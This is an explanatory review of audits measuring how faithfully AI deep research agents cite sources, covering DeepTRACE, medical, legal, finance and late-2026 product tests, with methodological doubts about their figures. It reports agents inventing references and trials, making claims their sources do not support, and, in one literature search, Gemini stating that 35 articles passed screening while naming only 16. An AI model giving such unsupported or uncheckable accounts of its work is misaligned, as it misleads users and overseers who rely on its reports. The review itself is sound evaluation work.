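The broadest audit is *DeepTRACE*, a paper by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues from the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning. *DeepTRACE* tested ordinary AI search engines and deep research modes on 303 questions, with results dated 27 August 2025. Of these, 168 came from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public debates, and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The wording of the debate questions favors one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

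A language model splits each answer into statements and marks the ones that help answer the question. The software then fills in two grids. The *citation matrix* shows which sources each statement cites, and the *support matrix* shows which listed sources support it, whether or not the statement cites them. This table combines both grids for four statements about the invented town that closed its High Street to cars.

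| Statement | Council (A) | Newspaper (B) | University (C) | Shopkeepers (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily visitors rose by a quarter | Cited, supports | Supports | – | – |
| Nitrogen dioxide fell by 18% | – | – | Cited, supports | – |
| Shop takings rose | – | Cited | – | Supports |
| The closure caused the fall in nitrogen dioxide | Cited | – | Cited | – |

Five of the eight measures come from these grids.

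| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all citations | 2/5 = 40% |
| Citation thoroughness | Accurate citations ÷ all cases in which a source supports a statement | 2/4 = 50% |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports ÷ all relevant statements | 1/4 = 25% |
| Uncited sources | Listed sources that no statement cites ÷ all listed sources | 1/4 = 25% |
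| Source necessity | Fewest sources that could support every supported statement ÷ all listed sources | 3/4 = 75% |

Citation accuracy is the same as citation precision. The statement about shop takings lowers citation accuracy, but it doesn't count as unsupported because the shopkeepers' survey backs it up. An unsupported statement is close to a fabrication, except that the agent may have read a supporting page and left it off the list.

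The other three measures are the share of statements that are relevant, the share of debate answers that are one-sided, and the share that are both one-sided and worded with complete confidence. An answer counts as one-sided only if it has no statement supporting one of the sides, so a single opposing statement is enough to avoid the label.

| Deep research mode | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Unsupported statements | One-sided answers |
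|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| You.com | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% | 80.1% |
| You.com ARI | 39.3% | 96.8% | 62.9% | 0% |

The last row, for a second You.com research product, doesn't appear in the preprint by Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025). Without that row, citation accuracy ranges from 50 to 79%. Gemini's figure is uncertain because both versions of the paper give 50.3% in the table and 40.3% in the text.

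OpenAI's agent did best overall, but its answers were long, and at these rates a typical one contained about 15 unsupported statements. Based on an earlier study of users, the team considers at least 90% citation accuracy and fewer than 10% unsupported statements acceptable, and no product met either threshold. The paper labels OpenAI's product "GPT-5", but The Decoder reports that it ran on o3 and o4-mini until February 2026.

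The one-sided answers partly reflect the questions. OpenAI's agent mainly argued for a ban when asked "why should we ban bottled water?" and against one when asked why we should not. Some users would say they had asked for a one-sided answer. But deep research sounded less certain than ordinary search. Perplexity's search answers were one-sided and fully confident on 82% of debate questions, compared with 6% for its deep research mode.

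### Doubts about the DeepTRACE figures

Some of the published averages are hard to reconcile. They imply that a Perplexity deep research answer had about seven relevant statements, almost none of them supported, and about six citations, three or four of them accurate. But a citation is accurate only if the source supports the statement, so most of the accurate citations would have to belong to statements the judge classified as irrelevant. According to the judge's instructions, however, sentences with citations are almost always relevant.

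The shares of relevant and unsupported statements also add up to exactly 100% for three of the seven configurations in the deep research results, which is an odd coincidence if the two measure different things. Gemini's answers listed about 33 sources but contained only about five citations, so the table's figure of 14.5% for uncited sources looks too low. The printed formula divides *cited* sources by listed ones, and 14.5% of 33 is about five, so the figure may be the share that Gemini did cite.

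The software couldn't retrieve about 15% of the pages, and the team left them out. A statement supported only by one of these pages would count as unsupported.

The judge's verdicts on support correlated at only 0.62 with human verdicts in a sample of 100. If half of those cases were supported and the judge erred equally often in both directions, it agreed with people about 81% of the time. Such a judge would give a report with perfect citations a score of about 81%, so OpenAI's true score could be higher than the reported 79.1%. Perplexity's 97.5% is too doubtful to use as a fabrication rate.

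### Medicine

Medical audits are smaller. *Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. In one, Keplinger and colleagues had five agents write a literature review on dermatology. About 95% of the references from OpenAI's agent were identifiable, and about 70% were completely correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity invented authors or titles in 47 to 50% of their references.

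OpenAI's result looks much worse when its statements are checked against the papers they cite. More than half of the cited statements contained at least one subtle inaccuracy or misrepresentation of the source. Errors like these are hard to spot without expertise. Another study compared a review by OpenAI's agent with one by a person, both on oculomics, which looks for signs of general disease in the eye. Non-experts could hardly tell the two apart, even though the AI-written text included trials that don't exist and wrong statements about regulatory approval.

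Other results are better. One study that Wong and colleagues cite found citation precision above 90% for OpenAI's agent and Grok 3. Wong and colleagues also asked OpenAI's agent a question about cancer immunotherapy, checked its answer against the original papers and found no errors. They checked only one answer and warn against expecting the same from other tasks.

### Law

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17 to 33% of queries, although some had been sold as hallucination-free. These tools answer questions using retrieved documents and are not deep research agents. A different study found a rate of at least 58% for general-purpose models. Both results are shares of queries, so they aren't comparable with shares of claims or citations.

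The same paper cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. These cases show that people file AI-written claims without checking them. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted doing this with a Westlaw AI tool. The increase in cases doesn't show that the tools are getting worse, since more lawyers use them and courts look for the problem.

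### Finance

In their finance audit, Haque and colleagues checked the claims in investment reports written by deep research agents against the cited sources. The reports covered 25 companies and used two formats copied from research firms A and B. A claim counted as "unverifiable" if its link was too general, led to a page that keeps changing, or didn't open.

| Agent | Format A: supported | Format A: unsupported | Format A: unverifiable | Format B: supported | Format B: unsupported | Format B: unverifiable |
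|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o3) | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% | 83.0% | 10.8% | 6.1% |
| Perplexity (Sonar Reasoning) | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% | 81.0% | 17.2% | 1.7% |
| Gemini (2.5 Pro) | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% | 45.0% | 11.7% | 43.3% |
| Grok 4 | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% | 40.6% | 45.7% | 13.7% |

Gemini's support rate fell by 25 points when only the format changed, but its share of unsupported claims also fell. The whole drop in support came from links that the checker couldn't check. Among the claims it could check, about 80% had support in format A and 79% in format B. Grok's support rate also fell, but because more of its claims failed the check.

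Haque and colleagues also checked the analysts' own reports. These often lack citations, so a language model searched the web for evidence instead. It confirmed 76% of the claims in firm A's reports and labeled 5% as errors, many of which turned out to involve rounding or conflicting evidence. For firm B, it confirmed only 51%. This method differs too much from the one used on the agents' reports for a fair comparison, but the results show that a claim can fail a check without being wrong.

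### Products in late 2026

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent versions of nine products on 40 tasks. It scored evidence out of 100, based on the quality of the sources and how well they support the report. ChatGPT's deep research on GPT-6 scored 86, Claude's Research feature on Opus 5 scored 70, and Gemini's agent on Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46.

These scores partly depend on how each report compares with the others, so adding or removing a product could change them. They aren't percentages of correct claims. The judge agreed with people on which of two reports had better evidence, or whether they tied, in only 47 of 80 cases. Several of the researchers work for Meituan, which makes LongCat, the product that came second on evidence with 84.

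*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage in July and August 2026 by asking agents to find articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. An earlier systematic search had found 102. ChatGPT's deep research named 40 of them, Gemini's 16 and Claude's 7. Gemini reported that 35 articles had passed its screening but didn't name the other 19, so nobody could check them.

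Limited access explains much of the shortfall. The team also ran two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, with and without a university library login. Codex found 82 articles with the login and 42 without it, while Claude Code found 79 with it and 15 without. This is stronger evidence than the medical comparisons that paywalls limit coverage, although the login also gave access to a subscription database.

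Current models also exaggerate how relevant a source is. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave Codex, Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM all 102 articles. The tools recognized all 18 articles that discuss the Spanish plume in substance, but they also classified 40 to 79% of the 84 articles that mention it only in passing as substantive. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims that a paper closely matched a research question. When the systems rechecked their own claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones.

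### The audits compared

The table includes two studies from earlier sections that tested the same products.

| Audit | Date | Products and versions | Questions | What counted as an error | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 2025 | OpenAI, Gemini, Perplexity | 100 research tasks | The cited page doesn't support the statement | Language model | OpenAI 22%, Gemini 19%, Perplexity 10% |
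| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | August 2025 | OpenAI, Gemini, Perplexity and others | 303 debate and expert questions | The cited page doesn't support the statement | GPT-5 | OpenAI 21%, Perplexity 42%, Gemini 50% or 60% |
| Keplinger and colleagues, in Wong and colleagues | 2025 | OpenAI and four others | One dermatology review | Any inaccuracy in a cited statement | The researchers | OpenAI over 50% |
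| Haque and colleagues | Published April 2026 | OpenAI (o3), Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Perplexity (Sonar Reasoning) | Reports on 25 companies | The source doesn't support the claim, or the checker can't verify it | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o | OpenAI 14–17%, Perplexity 19–24%, Gemini 30–55%, Grok 47–59% |
| Singha Roy and colleagues | 2026 | Gemini Deep Research | 125 research questions | A main conclusion materially overstates the evidence | GPT-5 | 85–93% |
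| Al Kalbani and colleagues | July–August 2026 | ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 | One literature search | The report doesn't name a known article | Comparison with a list of 102 | ChatGPT 61%, Gemini 84%, Claude 93% |
| Wu and colleagues | Published November 2026 | ChatGPT (GPT-6), Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and others | 40 research tasks | No error rate: a score for evidence out of 100 | GPT-5.5 | ChatGPT 86, Claude 70, Gemini 46 |

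Gemini's error rate ranges from 19% to 93% across the audits, mostly because they measured different things. The 19% is for individual citations and the 93% is for main conclusions, so both could be right. The finance results show how much the measured error rate depends on links that a checker can't open.

How an audit treats partial support can matter even more. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three open models on biomedical questions. Nearly all the papers the models cited existed, but only 37% of the citations fully supported the claim, and another 47% supported part of it. The error rate is 63% if partial support counts as an error and 16% if it doesn't. This may also help explain why Keplinger and colleagues found problems in more than half of OpenAI's cited statements, while the automated checks flagged only 14 to 22% of its claims or citations.

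The audits agree more on how the products rank than on the percentages. OpenAI's agent wrote better-supported reports than Gemini's in *DeepTRACE*, the finance audit and *CompareDR*, and gave more accurate references in the dermatology test. Du and colleagues found a small difference in Gemini's favor. Rankings for overall quality can be quite different from those for support. In *DeepResearchEval* (2026), Gemini's agent came first of nine commercial products with 8.5 out of 10, and OpenAI's scored 7.3. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have favored Google's product.

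### Whether newer versions are better

The 2025 results for OpenAI, Google and Perplexity are for versions that the companies have since replaced. The finance audit is dated 2026, but it also tested a replaced version, OpenAI's agent on o3. Even the two late-2026 tests covered different versions, one using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other Gemini 3.7 Flash.

None of these audits tested two versions of a deep research product with the same questions and the same judge, so they can't show whether the reports have become more faithful. OpenAI's citation accuracy of 79% in *DeepTRACE* can't be compared directly with its 86 points in *CompareDR* because the scores are on different scales.

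*Commit or Abstain?* is the closest thing to a repeated audit, but it covers ChatGPT models rather than the deep research product. It reports that the rate of hallucinated citations didn't fall consistently over eight generations of models, and that GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. This is evidence against assuming steady progress, but GPT-5.1 is now old, so the results don't show how current models would do.

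Wong and colleagues find that the latest models have largely stopped inventing references but still cite real papers for claims those papers don't support. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues released their questions and code, so another team could repeat *DeepTRACE* on current products. That team would need to regrade the 2025 answers with the same judge.
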